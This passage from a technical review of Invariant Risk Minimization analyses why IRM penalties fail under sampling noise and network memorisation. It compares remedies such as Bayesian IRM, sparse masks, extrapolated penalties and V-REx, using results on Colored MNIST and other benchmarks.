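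ERM needs only the term with $\nu$, but this does not make it the better choice, because the two methods may converge to different predictors. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift:

- Under covariate shift, the inputs change between environments but the mean label given the whole input does not. ERM and IRM then converge to the same predictor, and for a large class their bounds are nearly equal.
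- In other problems, some inputs are effects of the label (anti-causal variables) or share a hidden cause with it (a confounder). For linear models of this kind, $\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$ examples bring IRM's coefficients within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the stable ones. ERM stays biased with unlimited data.

The guarantee for the linear models is weaker than it looks. To halve the distance from the stable coefficients, the bound requires 16 times as many examples. The theorem also requires a stronger version of linear general position for rank 1, with at least $2d$ environments for $d$ inputs. For polynomial models of degree $p$, the required number of environments grows as $d^p$. The theorem also assumes that every candidate's coefficients exceed a minimum size. This assumption excludes the zero predictor, which would otherwise satisfy the constraint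 for any $\varepsilon$.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on versions of Colored MNIST. In the confounded version, colour depends on the noise that flips the label instead of on the label. In the covariate-shift version, colour correlates with the label only because of how they selected the examples. The table gives test error in per cent.

| Training images | Original: ERM, IRM | Confounded: ERM, IRM | Covariate shift: ERM, IRM |
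|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0, 77.1 | 65.2, 65.6 | 47.3, 42.8 |
| 10,000 | 74.7, 60.4 | 66.9, 59.3 | 15.8, 14.8 |
| 60,000 | 72.0, 32.8 | 67.6, 44.9 | 8.2, 9.6 |

The pattern agrees with the theory. More data hardly changes ERM's error on the original and confounded versions, whereas IRM improves steadily from 10,000 images onwards. IRM's 45% error on the confounded version is still only slightly better than guessing. The training lengths also differed, with 1,000 steps for IRM and up to 118,000 for ERM. With batches of 512, 1,000 steps is about 500 passes over the smallest dataset and 9 over the largest. Memorised labels may therefore explain IRM's failure at 1,000 images as well as sampling noise does.

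Their linear regressions with ten inputs show the effect of a fixed penalty weight. In the anti-causal case, IRM's squared error in the coefficients fell only from 0.61 with 500 examples to 0.54 with 2,000, while ERM's fell from 0.81 to 0.77. They chose $\lambda$ from values no larger than 0.1 and used only two environments, so there was little reason to expect the error to approach zero. Under covariate shift, ERM was more accurate at 2,000 examples, with an error of 0.018 against IRM's 0.035.

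Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many image benchmarks resemble covariate shift, because people label the images by looking at them. That would help explain why IRM often fails to beat ERM on these benchmarks.

### The bias of a squared minibatch gradient

Minibatches add sampling error of their own. Let $g_i$ be the derivative for example $i$, with mean $G$ and variance $V$ within an environment, and let $\hat{G}$ be the average over a batch of $B$ independent examples. The penalty should be $G^2$. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

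$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{G}^2] = G^2 + \frac{V}{B}.$$

Averaging over many batches does not remove the extra term, because every batch overestimates the penalty by the same expected amount. Two independent batches solve this. Their errors are uncorrelated, so the product of their averages has the right mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{G}_1\hat{G}_2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{G}_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{G}_2] = G^2.$$

For the invariant predictor in the two-bit example, $G = 0$ and $V = 0.1875$, so the whole expected penalty is error. With 500 examples from each environment, $V/B = 0.000375$. This looks negligible until $\lambda$ multiplies it:

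| $\lambda$ | False penalty per environment, 500 examples | False penalty per environment, 25,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0375 | 0.00075 |
| 10,000 | 3.75 | 0.075 |
| 1,000,000 | 375 | 7.5 |

The invariant predictor's actual risk is 0.375. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the small batch therefore adds an error ten times as large, which raises the predictor's expected objective to about 4.1, compared with 0.5 for the zero predictor.

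Multiplying two batch averages removes the bias but not the noise. With two batches of 500, the estimated penalty has a standard deviation of 3.75 at the same $\lambda$, and about half the estimates are negative. Arjovsky and colleagues propose a noisier version, which multiplies the derivatives of individual examples from two batches and sums the products. The sum must be divided by the batch size to match $G^2$, and with 500 pairs the result has a standard deviation about 22 times that of the product of averages. Ahuja and colleagues pair examples in the same way because this makes the penalty an ordinary average, so standard probability bounds apply.

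Neither version removes the error from having a finite dataset. Two batches drawn repeatedly from the same 25,000 images give an unbiased estimate of the squared derivative on those images, but the squared derivative on those images still exceeds the true value by $V/25{,}000$ on average. The last column of the table therefore applies to full-batch training too. At $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, noise alone would give a perfectly invariant predictor a penalty of 7.5 per environment, and training could lower this only by fitting the noise. This may explain why, when Kamath and colleagues ranked their IRMv1 runs on the original Colored MNIST by the training objective at that $\lambda$, the top-ranked run had a notably higher test loss than always predicting zero.

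The bias affects the path of training less than its size suggests. For predictors $cX_1$, which use only the digit, the bias adds $15c^2$ to the objective at $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and $B = 500$. This favours smaller outputs, but the true penalty rises so steeply on either side of $c = 0.5$ that the local minimum moves only to about 0.497. The bias makes $c = 0$ the better solution overall, but gradient descent that has already reached the invariant predictor would have to cross a high barrier in the objective to get there.

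### Small batches on Colored MNIST

Most IRM experiments on Colored MNIST compute each step from the full training set, as Arjovsky and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues compared this with batches of about 1,000 images for seven methods, including IRMv1 and IRMv0. They also tried three techniques from ordinary large-batch training: adjusting the learning-rate schedule, setting a separate learning rate for each layer, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which penalises solutions where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over test environments with different colour statistics.

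| Training | Mean of seven methods | IRMv1 | IRMv0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch of 50,000 | 67.02 | 67.13 | 65.39 |
| Full batch, adjusted schedule | 67.25 | 67.31 | 66.42 |
| Full batch, layer-wise rates | 67.34 | 67.44 | 66.76 |
| Full batch, SAM | 67.63 | 67.79 | 66.99 |
| Batches of about 1,000 | 68.44 | 68.33 | 68.37 |

Small batches improved every method by 0.8 to 3.0 points. SAM was the best of the large-batch remedies but achieved less than half the average gain that small batches gave. The gap between the best and worst methods also shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1 with small batches, so part of the apparent ranking of IRM variants came from the batch size.

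Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the randomness of small batches, which helps training escape sharp local minima. Their plots of the loss around the IRMv1 solution show a flatter region after small-batch training. The gain seems at first to conflict with the bias argument, since going from 25,000 examples per environment to 500 multiplies the false penalty by 50.

The two-bit calculation suggests how both can be true. The bias mainly raises the objective and shrinks the outputs a little, and accuracy depends only on the sign of the output. The bias probably does not explain the gain, because IRM-Game, which trains a separate head for each environment and has no squared-gradient penalty, also improved by 2.0 points. More frequent updates could have contributed. A direct test would compare the squared and two-batch estimates on the same small batches and report risk as well as accuracy.

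### Raising the penalty during training

Choosing $\lambda$ usually also means choosing when to apply it. Ahuja and colleagues followed the warm-up schedule of the original Colored MNIST experiments, increasing $\lambda$ after step 190. They used held-out data from the training environments to choose the later value from four candidates between 10,000 and 100,000. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$. Whether any selection method works without test data is a separate problem.

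A sharp increase in the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes the size of the gradient steps as well as their direction. If $\lambda$ jumps from 1 to 10,000 while the learning rate stays the same, the penalty's contribution to each step of plain gradient descent becomes 10,000 times larger. Dividing the whole objective by $\lambda$ avoids this without moving its minima, but it makes the risk's contribution very small.

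The underlying difficulty is that risk and penalty often pull in opposite directions. Take the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST with a digit weight of 0.5 and a colour weight of 0.1. Gradient descent on the risk alone would lower the digit weight and raise the colour weight. Gradient descent on the penalty alone would do the reverse. Wherever training on the weighted sum settles, the two gradients satisfy

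$$\nabla R = -\lambda\,\nabla P,$$

where $R$ is the total risk and $P$ the sum of the squared derivatives. Unless both gradients are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, and $\lambda$ only determines where they balance.

Chen and colleagues proposed Pareto IRM, which looks for a Pareto-optimal solution, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. In their two-bit example, the average risk and the IRMv1 penalty cannot single out the invariant predictor, so the method adds other invariance objectives. A penalty on differences in risk, for instance, would distinguish it, because the invariant predictor has the same loss in both environments while the spurious one has losses of 0.121 and 0.217.

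Chen and colleagues report that Pareto IRM was among the best-performing methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts. The user must still specify how much each objective matters, so the method replaces the search for $\lambda$ with a choice of preferences.

### How features disappear as the penalty grows

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* studies how a model's use of each feature changes as the penalty weight rises, using a method from Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics. Landau's theory uses the first few terms of an energy formula to predict, for example, how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. In the paper, the training objective replaces the energy, and how much the model uses a feature replaces the magnetisation.

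The basic model has one feature with coefficient $\beta = w\theta$ and weight decay of strength $\mu$ on both trainable numbers. Let $a$ be the average product of feature and label, $m$ the curvature of the loss, and $s$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. The paper considers a penalty that is quadratic in the trainable numbers, with weight $\lambda_2$, and one that is quartic, with weight $\lambda_4$. Training then ends at

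$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left\{|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2 s)},\; 0\right\}}{m + \lambda_4 s}.$$

The quadratic penalty reduces the numerator, which reaches zero at the finite value $\lambda_2 = (a^2/\mu - \mu)/s$. The quartic penalty only increases the denominator, so it shrinks the coefficient without ever removing it. With $a = 0.5$, $m = 1$, $\mu = 0.01$ and $s = 1$, the formula gives:

| Penalty weight | Coefficient, quadratic penalty only | Coefficient, quartic penalty only |
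|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 10 | 0.184 | 0.045 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.005 |

A stable feature with the same $a$ but a sensitivity of 0.1 would survive the quadratic penalty up to a weight of about 250. Any weight between 25 and 250 would therefore remove the spurious feature and keep the stable one, although with a smaller coefficient. Halving the weight decay $\mu$ roughly doubles the threshold, so a penalty weight tuned for one value of $\mu$ may be wrong for another.

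IRMv1 belongs with the quartic penalties, but with complications. For a feature of variance 1 whose average product with the label is $c_e$ in environment $e$, its squared derivative is

$$\left(\beta^2 - c_e\beta\right)^2 = c_e^2\beta^2 - 2c_e\beta^3 + \beta^4.$$

These terms are of fourth, sixth and eighth order in $w$ and $\theta$, and the sixth-order term is negative when $c_e\beta$ is positive. The penalty has no quadratic term, so it cannot stop a spurious feature from starting to grow. The paper predicts that the negative term can make the use of a feature rise and fall as $\lambda$ increases, with sharp drops at large $\lambda$.

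A small calculation shows how a drop can occur. Suppose the only feature has $c_e = 0.8$ in one environment and $0.6$ in the other, and there is no weight decay. If the risk and penalty are averaged over the environments, the best coefficient stays near 0.69 until $\lambda$ reaches about 50, then falls to about 0.01. A local minimum remains near 0.69 even when $\lambda$ is much larger, so a network that learned the feature during a warm-up could keep it after $\lambda$ increases.

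The experiments support the predicted differences between methods. In the two-number model and in ReLU networks, quadratic penalties removed the spurious feature at a finite penalty weight, quartic ones shrank it gradually, and IRM followed non-monotonic paths. These changes occurred at different penalty weights in different architectures, so the formulas predict the kind of change better than the weight at which it occurs.

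With 256 examples per environment, the penalty began to degrade stable features at lower weights than it did with 8,192. The paper attributes this to larger random fluctuations in the environments' statistics, the same kind of noise that makes the penalty nonzero even for a truly invariant predictor.

The best results came from penalties built with each feature's true sensitivity, which the experimenters knew because they had designed the data. The paper states that a finite set of training environments cannot determine these sensitivities without further assumptions. In practice, nobody can use the formula to compute in advance which penalty weights would remove the spurious features and keep the stable ones.

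## Why the penalty vanishes in networks that fit their training data

Sampling noise can give a truly invariant predictor a positive penalty, but when a network memorises its training set, its penalty falls to zero whatever features it uses. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that the vanishing penalty is the main reason IRM fails in deep networks.

### Zero training loss passes every invariance test

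Suppose that a network trained with squared loss fits every label, so that $f_i = y_i$ for each training example. The derivative inside the IRMv1 penalty is then

$$G_e = \frac{2}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y_i)\,f_i = 0$$

in every environment, because each term contains a residual of zero. It makes no difference whether the network got the outputs right by recognising digits, colours or individual images.

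A more flexible head would not help, because squared loss is never negative and so no head, linear or not, can improve on a loss of zero. The network therefore satisfies the constraint of the exact IRM problem, and since its total training risk is also zero, it solves that problem. Lin and colleagues prove this for any non-negative loss, provided the training set is finite and the network can fit all of it. They also show that such a network minimises the IRMv1 objective for every $\lambda$. Each objective has the same value for all perfectly fitting networks, so which one is learned depends on the training algorithm.

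The difference appears only on new data. Take two networks that have memorised the training images of the original Colored MNIST. On new images, one outputs $+1$ or $-1$ according to the colour and the other according to the digit. With the halved squared loss, the derivatives are:

| Feature used on new images | Training images | New images, colour noise 0.2 | New images, colour noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
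| Colour | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Digit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both networks are overconfident on new images. Multiplying the digit network's outputs by 0.5 would make them optimal in both environments, while the colour network would need a factor of 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. The training penalty is zero for both networks, so it shows neither their overconfidence nor the difference between them.

The penalty does little to stop a network from memorising its training examples, and a large $\lambda$ can encourage it to, because memorising lowers the penalty. If a network memorises a random fraction $s$ of its training examples and leaves its other outputs alone, each $G_e$ is multiplied by about $1-s$ and the penalty by about $(1-s)^2$. The ERM predictor in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST has a squared derivative of 0.0018 in each environment, which gives a penalty term of 18 at $\lambda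 = 10{,}000$. Memorising 90% of the examples would cut this to 0.18 without changing how the network uses colour on new images.

### How quickly the penalty fades under logistic loss

The logistic loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so no network reaches the zero-loss case exactly. But the penalty fades fast. Let the margin $m$ be the label times the output, which is positive when the prediction is right. If every example has the same margin, the derivative is

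$$G_e = -\frac{m}{1 + e^m}.$$

| Margin | Risk | Squared derivative | Weighted penalty, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.072 | 723 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.057 | 568 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.002 |
| 15 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |

At a margin of 10, the weighted penalty is still about 45 times the risk, but the network can reduce it by becoming more confident. Beyond a margin of about 1.28, larger margins lower both the risk and the penalty, so neither term pushes the network to stop using colour.

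Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, give a bound that also covers networks with a small but non-zero loss. If the total training risk is at most $\delta$, then in every environment

$$G_e^2 \le 2L\delta,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the derivative changes as the head changes. The proof takes one gradient step on the head, of size $1/L$. This step would lower the risk by at least $G_e^2/(2L)$, and the risk cannot fall below zero.

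They conclude that a network can pass the IRMv1 test while using spurious features if those features make the training loss low enough. The bound supports this only when the loss is very low. In the two-bit Colored MNIST, the ERM predictor has a total risk of about 0.44. At that risk, the bound allows a squared derivative of about 0.5, almost 300 times the actual value. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, even a risk of 0.01 allows a weighted penalty of 200 if $L$ is 1. With 25% label noise, a network can get its training loss close to zero only by memorising.

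The penalty also vanishes in methods that compare environments directly. V-REx penalises the variance of the risks, which is zero when every risk is zero. Fishr compares the variance of per-example gradients between environments, but each gradient has the slope of the loss at that example as a factor, and that slope is also zero. Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty vanishes for risk variance and for InvRat, a method that estimates violations of invariance with a minimax game. Under logistic loss, two environments with margins of 9 and 10 differ in risk by 0.00008, which adds about 0.000015 to the V-REx objective at $\lambda = 10{,}000$.

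### Memorisation and sampling noise

Sampling noise affects even a model with two coefficients, as in the shifted environments of Kamath and colleagues. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the damage. Memorisation requires enough capacity to fit individual examples, and no $\lambda$ helps once the penalty is zero. More data helps with both problems, but a larger network makes memorisation easier.

Even a network large enough to memorise its training data may not do so during training. A network with three layers and 390 hidden units per layer has about 306,000 parameters on the usual Colored MNIST inputs, several for each of the 50,000 training images. Lin and colleagues still obtained 67% test accuracy with IRMv1 on a network of this width. Their theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but whether training finds one also depends on how long it runs, the regularisation and the order in which the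 network learns features.

*Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves the stronger result that, in some problems, a network that fits all its training data cannot be invariant on the underlying distribution.

### Evidence on model size

*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) shows how IRMv1 performs when a network can fit the labels easily, although it used only one size of network on the two-class task, with 166,914 parameters. In the training data for two variants of Colored MNIST, the digit agreed with the label 15 percentage points more often than the colour did. With 25% label noise, IRMv1 reached 71.6% test accuracy and ERM 61.6%. Without label noise, ERM reached 92.7% and IRMv1 91.0%, even though IRMv1 trained for 10,000 steps, 20 times the usual number.

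A network trained on greyscale images reached 97.9% in the noise-free variant, so colour still harmed both methods. Choe and colleagues suggest that the digits predicted the label so well that the difference in colour statistics was too small for IRMv1 to use. Vanishing derivatives are another possible explanation, since IRMv1 fitted 98.3% of the training labels, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

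Lin and colleagues did vary the size of the network. They first trained three-layer networks with ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images and tracked an invariance penalty without training on it. They also measured the share of test predictions that were vulnerable to a change of colour. Both rose as the networks learned to use colour. The penalty then fell to zero as the networks memorised their training images, while 60–70% of test predictions still depended on colour. The penalty fell faster in wider networks and in those trained on fewer images.

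Training on the penalties reduced the reliance on colour but did not remove the problem. The penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and InvRat all fell to about zero while 20–40% of test predictions remained vulnerable. Test accuracy also dropped sharply with less data, as these results for networks with 390 hidden units per layer show (in per cent):

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | ERM without colour |
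|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 20,000 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

With 10,000 images, increasing the width from 64 to 1,024 units lowered the accuracy of V-REx from 55.2% to 32.4%. The accuracy of Bayesian IRM, the method the paper proposes, fell only from 67.4% to 63.5%. On inputs of the usual size, this change in width increases the number of parameters from about 29,000 to 1.45 million.

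They also fitted a linear regression with four input variables, where the test error of IRMv1 rose from 2.15 with 5,000 examples to 13.75 with 500. Four coefficients cannot memorise 500 noisy labels, so sampling noise must explain the increase. The experiments on network width are better evidence for the effect of capacity because they keep the amount of data fixed.

In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion from their own experiments and theoretical analysis. Large networks are easier to train, but the extra capacity that can benefit ERM makes IRM overfit. The two papers share two authors, so their findings are not fully independent.

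Later work supports the mechanism more clearly than the size of the effect. Yoshida and Slavakis compared a three-layer network of about 0.3 million parameters with ResNet-18, a standard image network of about 11.7 million. On the full Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 65.7% with the small network and 64.7% with the large one, a difference well within the variation between runs. The networks also differ in architecture, and Yoshida and Slavakis selected models using data from the test environment, which can hide overfitting late in training. Still, a network 39 times larger did not cause the kind of collapse that Lin and colleagues saw with 10,000 images.

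In the same study, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero over the last 50 epochs, but its test accuracy was lower than the proposed alternatives'. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to overfitting. That is plausible, but an invariant predictor would also have a penalty close to zero, so to tell the two apart we need to compare the training penalty with the penalty on new data.

### A posterior over heads

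Bayesian IRM replaces the single head with a probability distribution over heads. The idea is that, on invariant features, the heads that explain one environment's data should also explain the data from all environments together. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Keep the representation fixed and fit a Gaussian distribution $q$ over the head's weights to the pooled data. The fit balances the likelihood of the labels against the distance from a prior centred on zero.
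2. Fit a separate distribution $q^e$ in the same way to each environment $e$.
3. Update the representation to explain the labels well under $q$, with a penalty for any environment whose own $q^e$ explains its labels better.

If $D_e$ is the data from environment $e$ and $u$ contains the weights of the representation, the third step minimises

$$\sum_e \Big(-\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D_e \mid w,u)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{q^e}[\ln p(D_e \mid w,u)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D_e \mid w,u)]\big)\Big).$$

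To save time, Lin and colleagues obtain each $q^e$ by moving the mean of $q$ one gradient step towards a better fit on environment $e$, leaving the variance unchanged. They also use the same random numbers to sample from $q$ and $q^e$, so much of the sampling error cancels. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 on the small network and 1.1 times as long on ResNet-18.

With the one-step shortcut, the penalty is approximately a squared gradient, as in IRMv1, but the loss is averaged over many heads, which can keep the penalty from vanishing. Suppose every example has a margin of 10 under a head of 1, and heads are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Some sampled heads are negative and get every label wrong, so the derivative of the average logistic loss is about $-0.30$, compared with $-0.00045$ for the single head. Doubling all the margins increases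 its magnitude to about $0.49$, so this penalty discourages the large margins that make the IRMv1 penalty vanish.

The benefit of averaging over heads depends on the loss. For squared loss and a linear head, averaging the loss over heads drawn from a distribution with fixed variance adds a term that does not depend on the distribution's mean. The derivative with respect to the mean is therefore the same as for a single head, so it is still zero if the mean head fits every label.

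A distribution over heads also cannot recover information that the representation has lost. If a network has turned every training image into a single feature that contains only its label, the transformed data look alike in every environment. Fitting heads to these data cannot reveal whether the network will rely on colour for new images, however much uncertainty the method allows over the heads. The theoretical guarantee is that the penalty goes to zero as the data grow if the representation has no spurious features. It does not establish that a small penalty on finite data implies invariance.

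The experiments suggest that Bayesian IRM works by keeping the network from memorising its training data. With 10,000 Colored MNIST images, Bayesian IRM reached 66.7% accuracy in training and 66.4% in testing, compared with 86.4% and 35.6% for IRMv1. The share of its test predictions vulnerable to colour also fell towards zero, which is direct evidence that the network relied less on colour outside the training set.

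Bayesian IRM's gains over IRMv1 were smaller on harder data but still substantial. Lin and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on images of objects against coloured backgrounds, where Bayesian IRM reached 78.1% accuracy and IRMv1 71.4%. On natural photographs combined with a spurious digit, Bayesian IRM reached 59.3% and IRMv1 51.3%. An ERM network trained without the spurious feature reached about 84–85% on both, so much of the harm from that feature remained. The advantage was much smaller in the later comparison by Yoshida and Slavakis, where Bayesian IRM averaged 68.8% over four datasets and IRMv1 68.2%.

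### A sparse mask

Sparse IRM limits which features the head can use. As *RELand* (2023), a paper on predicting landmine risk, describes it, the method learns a random mask to filter out spurious features. In outline, each feature $j$ has a probability $s_j$ of passing through, and training samples a mask $m$ of zeros and ones from these probabilities:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w,\,s}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim s}\Big[\sum_e R^e\big(w \circ (m \odot \Phi)\big) + \lambda\,P_e\big(w \circ (m \odot \Phi)\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j \le K.$$

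$P_e$ is the invariance penalty in environment $e$, $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask, and $K$ limits how many features pass on average. Training updates the probabilities along with the network, so features that reduce the risk without raising the penalty become more likely to pass.

The mask and the penalty have to work together. Without the penalty, training a mask that could pass only one feature of the original Colored MNIST would wrongly select colour, because colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy and the digit with only 75%. The penalty can correct this choice only while it differs between the two features, so the mask has to limit the features before the network memorises its data.

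Limiting the number of features also restricts a network less than limiting its capacity. If the mask acts only on the last layer's features, a large network below it can encode every training label in a single feature. Removing weights throughout the network would restrict memorisation more directly. With either method, sparsity restores the constraint on new data only if the remaining model is too small to fit individual examples and the penalty then selects the stable features.

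Researchers have not fully settled the theory of when this selection works. In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee (2025) claim "the first correct non-asymptotic analysis" (one that applies to finite samples) of sparsity in the original formulation. The word "correct" implies that they consider the earlier analysis faulty.

*RELand* uses a related design for tabular data. It averages the mask over the whole training set, so the same features pass for every example. A mask that varied between examples would give the network another way to fit individual labels.

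### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis try to compensate for training environments that vary too little. Their method builds on risk extrapolation (the idea behind V-REx), which combines the environments' risks using weights that add up to 1. Some weights may be negative, so the combination can represent an environment more extreme than any in the training data.

This works for risks because a risk is an average over the data, so a weighted sum of risks is the risk on the corresponding mixture of distributions. The IRMv1 penalty squares an average, which breaks this relation. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square the derivative for each example before averaging:

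$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\left(\frac{d}{dw}\,\ell(w\,\Phi(X), Y)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

They propose two penalties based on $J_e$. The first finds the worst combination of environments in which every weight is at least $\alpha_{\min}$. For $E$ environments, it equals

$$C_{mm} = (1 - E\,\alpha_{\min})\,\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e.$$

The second adds the variance between environments, with a weight $\gamma$:

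$$C_v = \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_e(J_e) + \sum_e J_e.$$

Replacing the IRMv1 penalty with $C_{mm}$ or $C_v$ gives mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1.

In Colored MNIST, the training environments have colour noise of 0.1 and 0.2. With $\alpha_{\min} = -1$, the most extreme weights are 2 and $-1$, which give colour noise of 0 or 0.3. In the image experiments, $\alpha_{\min}$ was never below $-1$, so the method never simulated colour noise close to the test environment's 0.9.

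Squaring before averaging also changes what the penalty measures. If $V_e$ is the variance of the derivative between examples, then

$$J_e = G_e^2 + V_e.$$

Yoshida and Slavakis prove that $J_e$ is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty. Unlike that penalty, it is not zero for an invariant predictor when the labels are noisy. In the two-bit Colored MNIST with halved squared loss, $J_e$ is 0.1875 in both environments for the invariant predictor, and 0.18 and 0.10 for the ERM predictor. ERM therefore has the smaller sum, and adding the variance with any $\gamma$ up to 1, the largest value in the image experiments, does not change this. With logistic loss the invariant predictor has the smaller sum, with 0.23 in both environments against 0.41 and 0.22 for ERM.

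For squared loss, $J_e$ is zero exactly when every output is either correct or zero. A network that fits all its training data therefore has $J_e = 0$ in every environment, so a penalty that combines these values cannot be positive. The paper's bound explains why the original penalty can be too small, but the new penalties have no corresponding guarantee of invariance. They fell less sharply during training than the IRMv1 penalty, which may help to prevent memorisation, but this does not restore the constraint on new data once the network has memorised its training data.

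Yoshida and Slavakis trained ResNet-18 on four image datasets. Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits with clothing, while PACS and VLCS contain images from different visual styles or sources. Test accuracy, averaged over three runs, was as follows (in per cent):

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 |
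| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 | 69.3 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 | 68.0 |

v-IRMv1 leads ERM by about 21 points on average, but all of the lead comes from the two coloured datasets, where it is ahead by 37 and 46 points. It is 0.8 points behind ERM on PACS and 0.7 points ahead on VLCS, both within the variation between runs. The coloured datasets are also the ones where Yoshida and Slavakis selected models on the test environment. For PACS and VLCS they used held-out data from the training environments.

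On Colored MNIST, the advantage over IRMv1 was 3.4 points with ResNet-18 but only 0.2 points with the small network. mm-IRMv1 did better with the small network, reaching 67.0% against 65.7% for IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis suggest that the maximum in $C_{mm}$ makes large networks harder to train because the environment with the largest penalty can change abruptly.

Accuracy does not directly show whether a predictor has become more invariant, so *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) also compares calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An invariant predictor with an optimal head should be well calibrated in every environment. In the later ResNet-18 experiments on Colored MNIST, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at test was 10.4 percentage points for IRMv1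 and 10.5 for both extrapolated versions. Accuracy improved but calibration did not, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the constraint holds better on new data.

The method gave a clearer improvement on linear regressions with ten coefficients. For the pair of environments with the largest relative gain, mm-IRMv1 reduced the error in the coefficients on the causes by 72% compared with IRMv1. But each environment had 1,000 noisy examples, so the model could not memorise them, and the search for $\lambda$ included only 1 and 10, which may be too low for IRMv1. The experiment is therefore evidence about similar environments and weak penalties rather than large networks.

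### Weight decay, early stopping and held-out data

Ordinary regularisation can also discourage memorisation. Lin and colleagues tested weight decay and early stopping with IRMv1 on 10,000 Colored MNIST images:

| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 95.2 | 21.8 |
| 0.001 | No | 86.4 | 35.6 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.2 | 41.9 |
| 0.01 | No | 65.3 | 49.8 |
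| 0.01 | Yes | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| 0.1 | No | 50.5 | 50.4 |

Without weight decay, the network must have memorised many labels, because colour alone gives only about 85% accuracy in training. A weight decay of 0.01 prevented most of the memorisation, but test accuracy rose only to the level of guessing. Even without memorisation, the penalty still has to separate the digit from the colour, and strong weight decay can suppress the digit before that happens.

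*Malign Overfitting* recommends imposing invariance on held-out data instead. The first stage trains the network on one part of the data, and the second enforces the constraint using examples the network has not seen. In the example with the two memorising networks, the best multiplier for the colour feature on held-out images would be 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, while the best multiplier for the digit feature would be 0.5 in both. A second stage that could only reweight these two features would then select the digit.

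Unlike the other remedies, this approach tests the constraint on data that can reveal a violation. However, the second stage must have few trainable parameters, because if the penalty on the held-out data trained the whole network, the network could memorise those examples too. A small second stage is still subject to sampling noise, and it can use only the features that the first stage learned.

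## Penalties that match risks or gradients across environments

Held-out data can expose memorisation, but it cannot expose the non-invariant solution in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, because that solution's IRMv1 penalty is zero on new data too. Several methods therefore replace the optimality test with a penalty on differences between environments in a statistic such as the risk. This avoids the inner optimisation, but it helps only if the statistic has the same value in every environment for the predictor we want.

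### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which penalises the variance of the training risks:

$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\left(R^e(\Phi)\right)$$

The penalty adds almost no cost because training computes the risks anyway. With $m$ environments and average risk $\bar{R}$, the gradient of the objective is

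$$\sum_e \left(1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\left(R^e - \bar{R}\right)\right)\nabla R^e,$$

so V-REx is ordinary training with a changing weight on each environment. The weight can be negative. With two environments and $\beta = 10{,}000$, training deliberately raises the risk of any environment that is more than 0.0001 below the average.

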